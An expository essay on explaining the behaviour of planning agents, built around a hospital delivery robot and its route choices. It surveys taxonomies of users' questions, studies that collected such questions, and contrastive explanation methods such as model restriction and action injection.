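# Explaining the behaviour of planning agents: questions, justifications and differences in knowledge

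## Planning agents and what explaining them involves

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a plan for reaching the goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) lists warehouse robots, self-driving cars, search and rescue, medical treatment and freight among the uses of automated planning. A planning agent is a machine or program that acts on such a plan, and the people who work beside it or depend on it will sometimes ask why it acted as it did.

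Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisers of an earlier generation of AI, already regarded the ability to justify a conclusion as essential. A programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later shaped the modern field of explainable AI. Much of the early work in that field dealt with systems that make one decision at a time, such as neural networks that classify inputs, as Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) recount in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. Agents got less attention and still do, according to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Planning researchers have meanwhile developed their own branch, explainable AI planning (XAIP), which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) surveyed in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision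 Making*.

### A robot with four routes

A hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The main corridor would have a cost of 4, but it is closed. A route through a service door would have a cost of 7, but the door needs a badge that the robot lacks. The outer corridor has two legs with costs of 4 and 5, for a total of 9. The lift route has two legs with costs of 3 each, but the robot's cost settings add a noise penalty of 5 to the second leg because patients sleep along it. The lift route therefore totals 11, so the robot takes the outer corridor.

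A nurse is waiting for the medicine. She believes that the main corridor is open, and she does not know about the noise penalty or the service door. Her understanding is otherwise correct.

| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Usable by the robot? | The nurse's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main corridor | 4 | No, closed | 4, open |
| Service door | 7 | No, needs a badge | Unknown to her |
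| Outer corridor | 4 + 5 = 9 | Yes (taken) | 9 |
| Lift | 3 + (3 + 5) = 11 | Yes | 6 |

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an indoor delivery robot whose cost function penalises driving through private areas, so it may take a longer, less intrusive route instead of a quicker one. Someone who sees only the detour can't tell whether it is a mistake.

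### Models, plans and policies

A planner needs the task in a form it can compute with, and that description is the model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as five parts, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the pharmacy" or "the main corridor is open". A state settles every one of them. By convention one writes down only the true facts, and anything missing from the list is false.
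- A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run) and effects (facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false).
- I is the starting state.
- G is the goal. It usually fixes only a few facts: the medicine must be on the ward, and where the lift happens to be standing at that moment makes no difference.
- C gives each action a positive cost.

An action a can run in state s only if all its preconditions are among the facts true in s. Running it produces the state s′ = (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a), which is the old list of facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. Driving the first leg of the outer corridor requires "the robot is at the pharmacy", deletes that fact, adds "the robot is at the far corner", and costs 4.

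A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if running the whole sequence from I ends in a state that satisfies G, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. The main corridor route is not a valid plan because one of its preconditions is false in the starting state, so the robot did not pass over a cheaper plan by avoiding it. The service door route is invalid for the same reason, because the robot lacks the badge. Of the two remaining routes, the one with a cost of 9 is better than the one with a cost of 11.

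The notation also shows where the nurse's misunderstandings lie. Her version of the task, which researchers call her mental model, has the same five parts with different contents. Her I wrongly includes an open corridor, her C omits the noise penalty, and her A lacks the service door action. In her model, the best plan is the main corridor at 4.

All of this relies on the simplifications of classical planning, the oldest and most studied form of planning. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists them as a finite, static world with a single actor, no explicit time, no simultaneous actions and no uncertainty. A working hospital violates all of these except perhaps finiteness. When an action can have more than one outcome, a fixed sequence of actions may fail as soon as something unexpected happens, so the planner has to return a policy π instead, which assigns an action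 to every state the agent could be in.

The usual framework for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the model gives each possible outcome of an action a probability. The robot that Sukkerd and colleagues describe may hit something if it drives at full speed past obstacles, so they work with expected totals. If q(s, a) is the amount of some concern, say travel time, that action a brings in state s, then the expected total from s onwards is

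J(s) = q(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · J(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: what the present step costs, plus what each possible continuation costs, weighted by how likely it is. They compute this separately for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The planner then minimises a weighted sum of all of them, and the weights express how much of one concern it will accept to reduce another. The hospital's noise penalty does the same job more crudely, as a single number added to a single leg.

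### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

When a bank's software turns down a loan, an explanation can rank the applicant's income, debts and collateral by how much each contributed to the decision. For a network that labels photographs, an explanation can highlight the pixels that affected the label. Researchers have applied the same methods to agents. Baier and colleagues object that the resulting explanations may show which inputs influenced the agent's choice of action, but not what the action contributes to the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle its consequences.

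When the robot leaves the pharmacy, the first leg towards the lift costs 3 and the first leg of the outer corridor costs 4. Judged on that step alone, the robot chose the worse option by taking the outer corridor. It did so because the remaining leg costs 8 by the lift but only 5 by the outer corridor. Highlighting what the robot's sensors registered at the pharmacy would not reveal this reason, since the deciding cost of 8 is for a stretch of floor that the robot did not drive on.

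In practice the gap can be much wider. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes an electricity network in which a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak. By evening, demand is too high for anyone to reconfigure the network, so the planner has to act hours before the need is visible.

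Long plans are also hard to explain. Baier and colleagues point out that a plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps, so even describing it takes work, before giving any reasons for it. And because an agent plans before it acts, circumstances can change in the meantime and the agent may change course partway through, which also needs explaining. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, predicts that people will find accounts of whole plans more familiar and easier to follow than accounts of single actions. That seems plausible, but he reports no test of it.

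Planning has one advantage over classification by neural networks, which is that the model is written down. Fox and colleagues cite the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that they should describe what actions do and leave the planner to choose among them. Anyone with the model can therefore check that the outer corridor is valid and costs 9 without knowing how the planner found it. Fox and colleagues also call planners transparent, by which they mean transparent to the programmer. They concede that a planner's internal quantities, such as its estimates of the distance to the goal, are the wrong terms for explaining anything to anyone else.

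### The plan, the algorithm and the model

A request to explain a robot can mean several things. Baier and colleagues distinguish between explaining its sequence of decisions and whatever led to them, explaining how its decision-making algorithm works, and explaining the environment in which it decides and acts.

For the hospital robot, an explanation of the decision sequence covers where the robot went, what each leg of the trip was for, and why this route was better than taking the lift. An explanation of the algorithm covers the search, including which routes the program examined, in what order, and when it stopped. An explanation of the environment covers the map and the numbers on it, including why the penalty is 5 and not 2, and whether the main corridor is still closed or reopened an hour ago without anyone updating the map.

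That last question is the reason to discuss the environment as well as the model. Chakraborti and colleagues used nearly the same division in 2020, separating the algorithm, the problem description and the plan, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats it in a passage on explainable planning. The newer version also covers how the agent arrived at its model and where that model differs from the world. A robot can follow a plan that is optimal in an outdated model, and an explanation that covers only the model would then be correct but of little use to someone waiting for medicine.

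### Who is asking

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term explainable agency for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Langley later wrote that a system has this ability if it can "provide, on request, the reasons for its activities". The 2017 paper's setting is a debriefing. After carrying out instructions with little or no contact, an agent summarises what it did and answers questions about particular choices. Langley, Meadows and colleagues consider this much harder than explaining each choice as it comes up, as a film recommendation system might.

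They ask for four abilities. The agent must be able to explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected of each. It must be able to report what it did, in as much detail as the listener requires. It must be able to explain how events departed from the plan and how it responded. And it must express all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise.

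The first ability affects what the agent must store. A robot that stores only the route it chose has no record of having considered the lift at 11 and rejected it. Langley and colleagues therefore want the agent to keep an episodic memory, a log of the options and values considered during planning and of anything unexpected that happened on the way. In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities.

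An agent may owe its reasons to very different people. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three audiences, and Sarwar still works with the same three:

- The end user works with the agent or lives with its decisions. On the ward this is the nurse, and arguably the sleeping patients as well.
- The domain designer is the author of the model, here whoever drew the robot's map and set the noise penalty at 5.
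- The algorithm designer develops the planner itself, and may never have set foot in the hospital.

In a small laboratory one person might fill the last two roles, but Chakraborti and colleagues argue that in most real applications different people fill them, and their expertise may not overlap at all. The roles matter because people in different roles need different things explained. A trace of the search helps a programmer find a fault but is no use to the nurse. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people who debug a system have invested enough in it to learn its terms, so an explanation can be difficult and still be useful to them. A working group at a 2024 seminar, reported in Baier, Keane and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise expected developers to need tools that take skill to operate and end users to need a short summary. Tulli and Aha, who edited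 *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, distinguish explainable agency from interpretable machine learning partly by its broader audience, since interpretable machine learning typically serves experts. They conclude that studies with human subjects are the best way to judge an agent's explanations.

### What the nurse might want to know

Knowing that the nurse is an end user is not enough to determine what explanation she needs. Suppose she asks the robot, "Why did you go that way?" Fox and colleagues treat this as one of the most basic questions anyone can ask about a plan, and as a good example of how much a simple question can leave unstated. People who ask it want some piece of knowledge that they lack and think the system has, but the question doesn't specify which piece.

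She probably expected the robot to take the main corridor, in which case the answer is that it is closed. That may not satisfy her for long, because the best remaining route on her map is the lift at 6, which will look better than the robot's route at 9 until she hears about the noise penalty. Or perhaps she saw the robot turn away from the lift and wondered where it was going. Then it is enough to say that the first leg of the outer corridor leads to the second, which ends at the ward. If she is deciding whether to rely on the robot for night deliveries, she might care whether the planner examined the lift route at all. The service door would hardly come into any of these answers, but the model's author might find it the most useful fact of all, because a badge would save 2 on every trip.

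The answer she needs depends on three things. The first is her question, including any alternative she has in mind but doesn't state. The second is the kind of account she wants, since justifying the route by the robot's goals and costs differs from describing how the planner found it. The third is how her knowledge of the task differs from the robot's model.

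## The questions people ask about plans

Besides "Why did you go that way?", the nurse might ask the robot how long the trip took, whether it could use the lift next time, or what it would do if someone left a bed across the corridor. People building an explanation system need some idea of which questions to expect and what would count as an answer to each. Some researchers have classified questions using what they know of planning or philosophy. Others have shown people a plan or a robot and collected their questions. These collections differ in how often people ask "why".

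### What the classifications sort by

Fox and colleagues list six questions. Three dispute a choice the planner made, and differ in how much the questioner specifies about the alternative. One arises when the planner finds no plan, and the other two arise when the agent is already acting and events differ from what somebody expected. Fox and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. For example, some planners keep improving their plan for as long as they run, so a user might ask whether ten more minutes would make a real difference.

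In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues sort four questions by subject: a single action, a whole plan, a policy or the task itself. They leave out execution, so the survey does not cover replanning.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and sorts questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. Answering a "what" question requires inferring from observed events which others must also have happened. A "how" question requires simulating a change to the situation to see whether the event still occurs, and Miller includes "what if" questions in this category. He ranks "why" questions as the hardest because answering them requires undoing events that happened and simulating others in their place.

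Researchers also often sort questions by scope. A local question is about one decision, and a global question is about how the system decides in general. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, associate "why" with local questions and "how" and "what" with global ones, and Sarwar repeats the association.

| Classification | Question | What would count as an answer |
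| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox and colleagues | Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison with what the questioner would have done |
| | Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that uses the alternative, or a demonstration that the actual plan is no worse |
| | Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | A comparison on that measure, or the fact that the planner used a different one |
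| | Why can't you do that? | An unmet precondition, or an argument that no valid plan exists |
| | Why do I need to replan now? | What has changed, and what in the plan relied on it |
| | Why do I not need to replan now? | Why the plan survives the surprise, or why the event was no surprise to the agent |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Why is this action in the plan? | A chain of effects and preconditions from the action to the goal |
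| | Why not this other plan? | An example of the kind of plan the questioner wants, for comparison, or the properties that any such plan must have |
| | Why is this policy optimal? | How often the action leads to good states, or what it does to each component of the expected total |
| | Why is the task unsolvable? | A change that would make it solvable, a simpler version that is still unsolvable, or a formal certificate |
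| Miller | What happened? | A factual account |
| | How did it happen? | The causes without which it would not have happened |
| | Why did it happen? | The causes that separate what happened from what the questioner expected |
| Krarup and colleagues | Local: why this decision? | Reasons for that decision in that plan |
| | Global: how does the system decide? | An account of the model, or of how the planner uses it |

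Some of these standards are fairly lenient. If someone asks why the robot didn't do something else, Fox and colleagues consider it usually enough to show that its plan is no worse. But that depends on the measure, and the questioner may not have named one. By the nurse's figures, the lift at 6 beats the outer corridor at 9. The robot could reply that it also counts noise, which makes the outer corridor better by 9 to 11. Fox and colleagues accept such a reply as valid if the robot's plan really is better on the robot's own measure, though it may not satisfy the nurse.

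One reply they rule out is "because it got me closer to the goal". This is true of nearly every action in any sensible plan, and the lift would have got the robot closer too.

### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

A contrastive question has the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is an alternative called the foil. The nurse may state the foil, as in "Why didn't you take the lift?", or leave the robot to guess it. Chakraborti and colleagues add that a foil can be partial. In "Why is the lift not in your plan?", the foil covers every plan that uses the lift rather than one specific plan.

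Miller, like most of the authors he reviews, holds that all "why" questions have a foil, even when nobody states it. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might have expected her to leave it closed, or to open the window, or Michael to open it instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, "The ward needed its medicine" would explain the robot taking either the outer corridor or the lift, so it cannot explain why the robot chose one over the other.

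The foil can also be a different time or a different agent. Suppose the nurse saw the robot use the main corridor yesterday and asks why it is going the long way round today. The closure explains the change, but the noise penalty doesn't if it also applied yesterday.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, think that some questions have no foil. In their view, people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity, and the answer then has to follow an unbroken chain of causes. The obvious way to supply a foil is to read "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?". The philosopher Peter Lipton objects that answering this takes all the causes of P, so nothing is gained. For a planner, this reading seems more useful than Lipton's argument suggests. If the outer corridor is forbidden, there is a definite best remaining plan, which is to take the lift at 11, and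 the robot can compare that plan with its original one. But the robot has then chosen the foil itself, and if the nurse expected the main corridor, a comparison with the lift is not what she wanted.

Miller distinguishes the foil in a contrastive question, which is an alternative to the outcome, from a counterfactual, which changes a cause. The two are easy to confuse, and some authors call the foil itself a "counterfactual". "Why the outer corridor rather than the lift?" compares the robot's route with another one. "What would you have done without the noise penalty?" changes the model and asks which route the robot would then take. If the penalty is p, the lift costs 6 + p and the outer corridor costs 9, so the robot would take the lift whenever p is below 3. At a penalty of 2 the lift would cost 8 and the robot would switch to it, but at 4 the lift would cost 10 and the robot would still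 take the outer corridor.

The two are related, since finding out that the robot switches below 3 also shows that it avoided the lift because of the penalty. But the nurse only needs to have expected something else to ask a contrastive question, whereas she can't ask the counterfactual question about noise because she doesn't know that the robot takes noise into account.

### The 168 questions of Krarup and colleagues

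*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) called for a formal taxonomy of the contrastive questions people ask about plans, and warned that contrastive answers might not suit every question. Krarup and colleagues provided such a taxonomy two years later. They expected people who know a model well to ask mostly local "why" questions, and collected questions to test this.

Fifteen people with no background in planning took part in the study through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They read detailed descriptions of three scenarios and watched an animation of a plan for each. In one, a family of five crosses a river with restrictions on sailing the boat; in another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages; and in the last, a robot arranges objects on a grid. The participants then watched each animation again and wrote down every question they could think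 of, along with the moment that prompted it and, if they had one, their reason for asking.

This produced 168 questions, of which 157 used the word "why", 6 "what" and 5 "how". The instructions for the packages and the grid allowed only questions about decisions or actions in the plan, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the river crossing had no such restriction and 65 of its 67 questions were also "why" questions.

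Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions by their fact and their foil, where A and B stand for actions:

| Type | Question | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FQ1 | Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | 10% |
| FQ2 | Why is A in the plan? | 75 | 45% |
| FQ3 | Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | 21% |
| FQ4 | Why does A happen outside a certain time window? | 6 | 4% |
| FQ5 | Why does A come before B, or after it? | 10 | 6% |
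| FQ6 | Why does A not happen within a certain time window? | 2 | 1% |
| FQ7 | Why does A happen at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | 4% |
| FQ8 | Not contrastive, or out of scope | 17 | 10% |

The types FQ1 to FQ7 cover 151 of the 168 questions, a share that the paper gives as 89.8% in one place and 89.9% in another. These are the questions that the paper's method can handle, because it can turn each of the seven types into a constraint on the planner. FQ8 contains the "what" and "how" questions plus six "why" questions that were unrelated to planning. One participant asked, "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?", and another asked why a pink square had turned green.

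"Why" questions were too common to be an accident, even though the significance test treats 168 questions from 15 people as if they were independent. The claim that the questions were contrastive is weaker than it looks, because when a participant named no alternative, the researchers supplied one by negating the fact. "Why is A in the plan?" became "Why is A in the plan, rather than not?". They put "what" and "how" questions in FQ8 because they considered these non-contrastive. Under these rules, almost any "why" question would count as contrastive. Only the 35 questions in FQ3 name another specific action that the participant expected instead.

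One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman in the boat, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. The researchers classed this as FQ3 because of the remark about the daughter. Without that remark, they would have classed it as FQ2.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of knowing a model well, because it had no comparison group of people who didn't. Krarup and colleagues rely instead on an account of a project to automate drilling. Its users mostly asked global questions during early development, while they were checking the model, and moved on to local questions about particular actions once they trusted it. This pattern is plausible, but the account covers only one project.

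### Where "why" is the minority

Other researchers have found very different proportions. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had 20 experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft watch a recorded match in pairs and try to make sense of one of the competitors. They told the players that this competitor was an AI with some flaws, and the players generally believed them, though it was actually a human professional. Of the 202 questions the pairs asked aloud, 148 were about what was happening in the game, and only 21, or about 10%, were about why the supposed AI had or hadn't done something. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on other kinds of system had found "why" and "why not" questions most in demand.

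The largest collection concerns household robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of robots cooking, cleaning or folding laundry, along with written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The participants asked 1,893 questions, which were sorted into 12 categories. The most common were questions about the details of what the robot did (21.4%), such as "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?", followed by questions about what the robot can do (12.6%) and requests for an assessment of how the task went (10.7%). "Why" questions came fourth (9.8%), and 28% of them included a foil. Questions about how the robot knew something (6.4%) or how it decided (5.4%) can also be requests for reasons, but even if all of them are counted, the total is under 22%.

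The participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question they had written, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Why" questions averaged 3.58 after statistical adjustment, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Questions about potential problems had the highest average, 4.01. Many of these were "what if" questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. There were 77 of them, more than the number of "why" questions with a stated foil. No category averaged below 3.5, so people did not regard "why" questions as unimportant. But explainable robotics research has concentrated on these questions, even though its future users ask them fairly rarely.

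The collections probably differ so much partly because the people asking the questions knew different amounts about what had happened. Krarup's participants had read a description of the scenario and could replay a short animation, so they had little need to ask what the plan was. The StarCraft players were trying to follow a complicated battle spread over a large map. A comparison within Wachowiak and colleagues' study points the same way. Questions about the details of what the robot did made up 36% of those prompted by written reports, but only 16% of those prompted by videos, where people had seen the details for themselves. The videos and reports also differed in other ways, which may have contributed to the gap.

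The instructions also affect which questions people ask. Wachowiak and colleagues asked for two questions directly about the scenario and then two more that went beyond it, which encourages people to ask what else the robot can do. The task matters too, because a river-crossing puzzle encourages viewers to look for a better move, whereas few people have a different plan in mind for emptying a tumble dryer.

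People's questions may also depend on their experience with robots. The 76 people with little experience devoted 23.3% of their questions to what the robot did, compared with 15.7% for the 24 with more. The experienced group asked more about potential problems and about how the robot decides. A nurse waiting for medicine may well be closer to the inexperienced group, and she probably most wants to know when it will arrive.

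### What the builders of planners ask

Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied planners that coordinate many robots at once, for example in a warehouse. They interviewed four experts and had ten more fill in a questionnaire. We can't tell from this study how common "why" questions are among experts, because the researchers took explanations to be answers to "why" questions and reworded everything else as a "why" question. For example, they turned "What should I change about the input to get behavior X" into a question about why the user did not get behaviour X, with the required change as the answer. This rewording obscures the fact that the user was asking for a fix and may have had no interest in the reason.

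The resulting list shows how much the taxonomy of Krarup and colleagues leaves out. The list has 23 questions, 13 of them about the plan itself, such as why one robot waits for another. The others concern the measure the planner optimises, patterns that recur over many problems, the algorithm, and the design of the whole operation ("why do I need this many agents?"). Four of the ten questionnaire respondents independently suggested asking why the algorithm takes so long to find a path, a question that no alternative plan would answer.

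Computing time also came up in *How experts explain motion planner output*, a survey by Brandão, Canal and colleagues of 29 experts on motion planning, which works out how a robot's body and joints should move through space. The questionnaire mentioned failures and unexpected movements. When asked what else needed explaining, the experts added long computing times and disappointing costs. The researchers inferred from the experts' other comments that planners should also explain why two constraints conflict. These experts spend their days debugging planners, so their concerns would be a poor guide to what the nurse wants.

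### Whether the wording settles the type

A robot cannot always tell what type of question it is being asked from the wording alone. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal question as a type plus the goals it is about, and notes that question words broadly correspond to types. But its examples show why the system needs a language model to sort the questions. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" contains no question word, and the system has to recognise it as asking whether the plan can include the goal of shopping. "Can you enforce it?" cannot be understood without the previous question. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate a question.

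The collections contain many similar cases. One of the StarCraft players asked, "What was the point of that?" Penney and colleagues counted this as a "why" question, surely correctly. Krarup and colleagues sorted their questions by question word, which would have made this a "what" question and therefore not contrastive. "Why" questions aren't always local either. One of the multi-robot experts asked why there is always congestion in a certain area, which is about the system's behaviour in general. "Why" also has two senses, which Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "how come?" and "what for?". The first is about causes, such as the physics that makes planets round, and the second is about purposes, such as making ball bearings round so that they roll. If the robot stops in the corridor and the nurse asks why, the question could be about a fault or a purpose.

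When a second person sorted 96 of the household questions into the 12 categories, the two annotators agreed on 79%. They disagreed on "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks", where the speaker might be asking about the robot's abilities or might just want to know about the forks. Wachowiak and colleagues concede that only the person who asked could settle such cases, and suggest that future studies have participants write down an answer that would satisfy them.

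The nurse's question "Why did you go that way?" is even harder to classify, because its type depends on what she expected. If she only wants to know what the first leg of the route is for, she is asking why an action is in the plan. If she expected the robot to take the lift, she is asking why it rejected another plan.

If she expected the robot to take the main corridor, the type of her question depends on whose model one uses to classify it. She thinks the corridor is open and the better route, so she wants to know why the robot didn't do something else. In the robot's model the corridor is unusable, so the answer is an unmet precondition, which Fox and colleagues list under "Why can't you do that?", a question she would not have asked.

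She would also ask the same question if she were right and the robot wrong. Brandão, Canal and colleagues point out in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* that people ask "why A rather than B?" both when they misunderstand the task and when the planner has produced a poor plan and theirs may be better. The hospital robot's route is optimal in its own model, so within that model only the first case applies, but a robot with a cruder planner might have taken the lift, and the question would then have been justified.

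The robot therefore has to guess the foil or ask for it. Miller mentions eye gaze, gestures and what a person would find abnormal as possible clues. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest considering what else was available. If someone asks why the robot packed an orange, the foil is probably one of the other fruits on the table. In the hospital, this narrows the options to the two routes the nurse knows from the pharmacy to the ward, the main corridor and the lift. To choose between them, the robot would have to know what she believes about each.

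## Why this plan rather than another

A foil makes the answer to a "why" question shorter. The robot's trip along the outer corridor had many causes, including the order for medicine, a charged battery and working motors. The robot would also have needed all of these to take the lift, so if the foil is the lift, the answer can omit them and give only the noise penalty. If the foil is the main corridor, the answer is the closure. Lipton's rule is that to explain why P happened rather than Q, it is enough to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q, without giving a full causal history.

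Most foils specify only part of a plan, as in "Why no lift?", so Krarup and colleagues treat a foil as a constraint, which many plans may satisfy. Only a few plans use the lift when one robot makes one trip, but when a fleet makes fifty deliveries, the question covers every schedule in which any robot takes the lift at any time.

There are two ways to answer a question about such a set. One is to compare a single member with the actual plan. If the lowest-cost plan that uses the lift costs 11, that one example is enough to show that no lift plan costs less than the actual plan, which costs 9. The other is to find a property that all the members share, such as a drawback.

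### From a question to a new planning problem

Krarup and colleagues compare single examples, and call their method model restriction. If Π is the robot's model and φ is the constraint taken from the question, they build a new model Π × φ, in which every valid plan is also a valid plan for Π and satisfies φ. The procedure has six steps:

1. The program takes in the model, the plan and the user's question.
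2. It turns the question into a constraint and compiles this into a hypothetical model, which is an ordinary planning problem.
3. The original planner solves the hypothetical model.
4. A separate program checks the resulting plan against the original model.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.
6. The user accepts one of the plans, or asks another question about either model.

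The compilation in step 2 is simpler than it sounds. Suppose the nurse asks, "Why didn't you take the lift?", and the program reads this as asking why the first leg of the lift route is not in the plan. It adds one new fact, "lift leg done", and changes the model as follows:

| Part of the model | Original | With the lift leg forced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, facts | Robot at the pharmacy, robot at the lift, medicine on the ward, and so on | The same, plus "lift leg done" |
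| A, actions | The first lift leg requires "robot at the pharmacy", deletes it, and adds "robot at the lift" | The first lift leg also adds "lift leg done"; other actions stay the same |
| I, starting state | Robot at the pharmacy, main corridor closed | The same, so "lift leg done" starts out false |
| G, goal | Medicine on the ward | Medicine on the ward and "lift leg done" |
| C, costs | 3 for the first lift leg | The same |

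The goal now requires the new fact, and only one action makes it true, so every valid plan has to include that action. The planner needs no special features to solve this problem, and it returns the lift route, with a total of 3 + 8 = 11. The program then removes the extra fact, confirms that the route also works in the original model, and shows the nurse the totals of 11 and 9 for comparison.

To forbid an action, the compilation adds a fact that starts out true and that the goal requires, and makes the unwanted action delete it. If the nurse asks why the robot used the outer corridor at all, the program forbids that route, and the new plan again uses the lift at 11. Krarup and colleagues have similar constructions for their other question types, including those about order and timing.

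If she asks about the main corridor instead, the planner finds no plan. The only action that could satisfy the new goal requires the corridor to be open, and no action opens it. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to others. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), for example, treats the user's suggestion as an extra constraint that can make the task unsolvable, and looks for a necessary subgoal that cannot be reached. For a single closed corridor, reporting the unmet precondition is enough.

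The method works without the robot knowing what the nurse believes, but the two must share names for the actions and objects. She can't ask about the service door because she has never heard of it. Because the comparison uses the robot's costs, she will see 11 for a route she thinks costs 6, and she won't know about the noise penalty unless the display breaks the 11 into its parts.

The user can ask a follow-up question, and Krarup and colleagues expect people to. Fox and colleagues give an example with two exploration rovers, in which a user asks why Rover0 took a rock sample. They read this as "rather than Rover1" and forbid Rover0 from taking it. The new plan takes 63 time units instead of 53, and Rover1 does all the work, so the user asks why. Forcing the planner to use Rover0 for something produces a plan in which Rover0 drives to a waypoint and stops there. When they then require Rover0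 to achieve one of the goals, the planner fails to find a plan. Rover0 can't reach the soil that needs sampling and doesn't carry the right camera, so taking the rock sample was the only useful job it could do. The user would have to infer this from the two new plans and the planner's failure to find a third.

### Injecting an action and replanning

Fox and colleagues had started with a more direct idea. The program executes the plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserts the user's action, and replans from the resulting state. But the planner may then undo the action and return to the original plan.

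The hospital robot example shows when this happens. Suppose the nurse's suggestion has taken the robot to the lift, and driving back to the pharmacy costs 3. Finishing the lift route costs another 8, while going back and taking the outer corridor costs 3 + 9 = 12, so the robot carries on and the nurse sees the plan she asked about. If the noise penalty were 10 instead of 5, finishing the route would cost 13, so the robot would turn round. The nurse would then see a plan that costs 15 and includes a pointless trip to the lift, and would learn nothing about going to the ward by lift.

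Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to revisit the state in which the user stepped in. The planner may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, but then the program can at least compare the cost of the detour with that of the steps it replaced.

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, implemented four versions of the idea and showed how each can go wrong. In their example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they suggest loading the second package into the same truck as the first.

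- Planning again from the start, with the suggested action as an extra goal, makes the planner swap the packages. The second package goes into the suggested truck, the first goes into the other one, and both trucks still leave. In other cases the planner might tack the action onto the end of a finished plan.
- Restricting the action to a time window gives the same swap.
- Planning only from the moment after the action does give a plan with one truck. But the earlier part of the plan stays as it was, and if the second driver starts a long way off, that driver still walks all the way to the trucks without being needed. The deliveries take 186 time units.
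- Planning the parts before and after the action separately removes the walk and brings the total down to 104. This version can still lose the context of the suggestion, for example if the user changes the first loading action instead of the second.

The user wanted to ask about using one truck, but the closest option on the menu was loading a package. Borgo and colleagues conclude that working out which parts of the context matter is itself a challenge. Their menu also offers only actions that are possible in the current state. In the hospital, this would leave out the main corridor, the first alternative the nurse would want to ask about.

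Later work by Krarup and colleagues still uses injection for questions of the form "why A in this state, rather than B?". As a result, a small difference in how the program interprets a question can greatly change the answer. In their warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares shelves while another, Jerry, moves two pallets, and the whole job takes about 20 minutes. Early on, Tom is standing next to one of the pallets. If the user asks why Tom never loads it, the planner finds a plan in which he does, and it takes 23.5 minutes. If the user asks why Tom prepares a shelf at that moment rather than loading the pallet, no plan exists, because Jerry is already carrying the other pallet by then, neither robot can prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, and no shelf is ready.

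### Krarup's second study

Krarup and colleagues tried their system on 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers. They imagined that they worked in the warehouse, and questioned the plan until they felt they understood it or stopped finding the system useful. Ten of them used the full system, which answered each question with an alternative plan and highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs. The other ten got the alternative plans without the highlighting.

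The group with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the other group. Both groups then rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 ("somewhat agree") with highlighting and 3 ("neutral") without it.

The paper reports this difference as highly significant, with t = 5.57 and p = 0.0000001. With two groups of ten people, that t would give a much larger p-value, so the test must have treated each person's answers to separate items as independent. The difference may well be real, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

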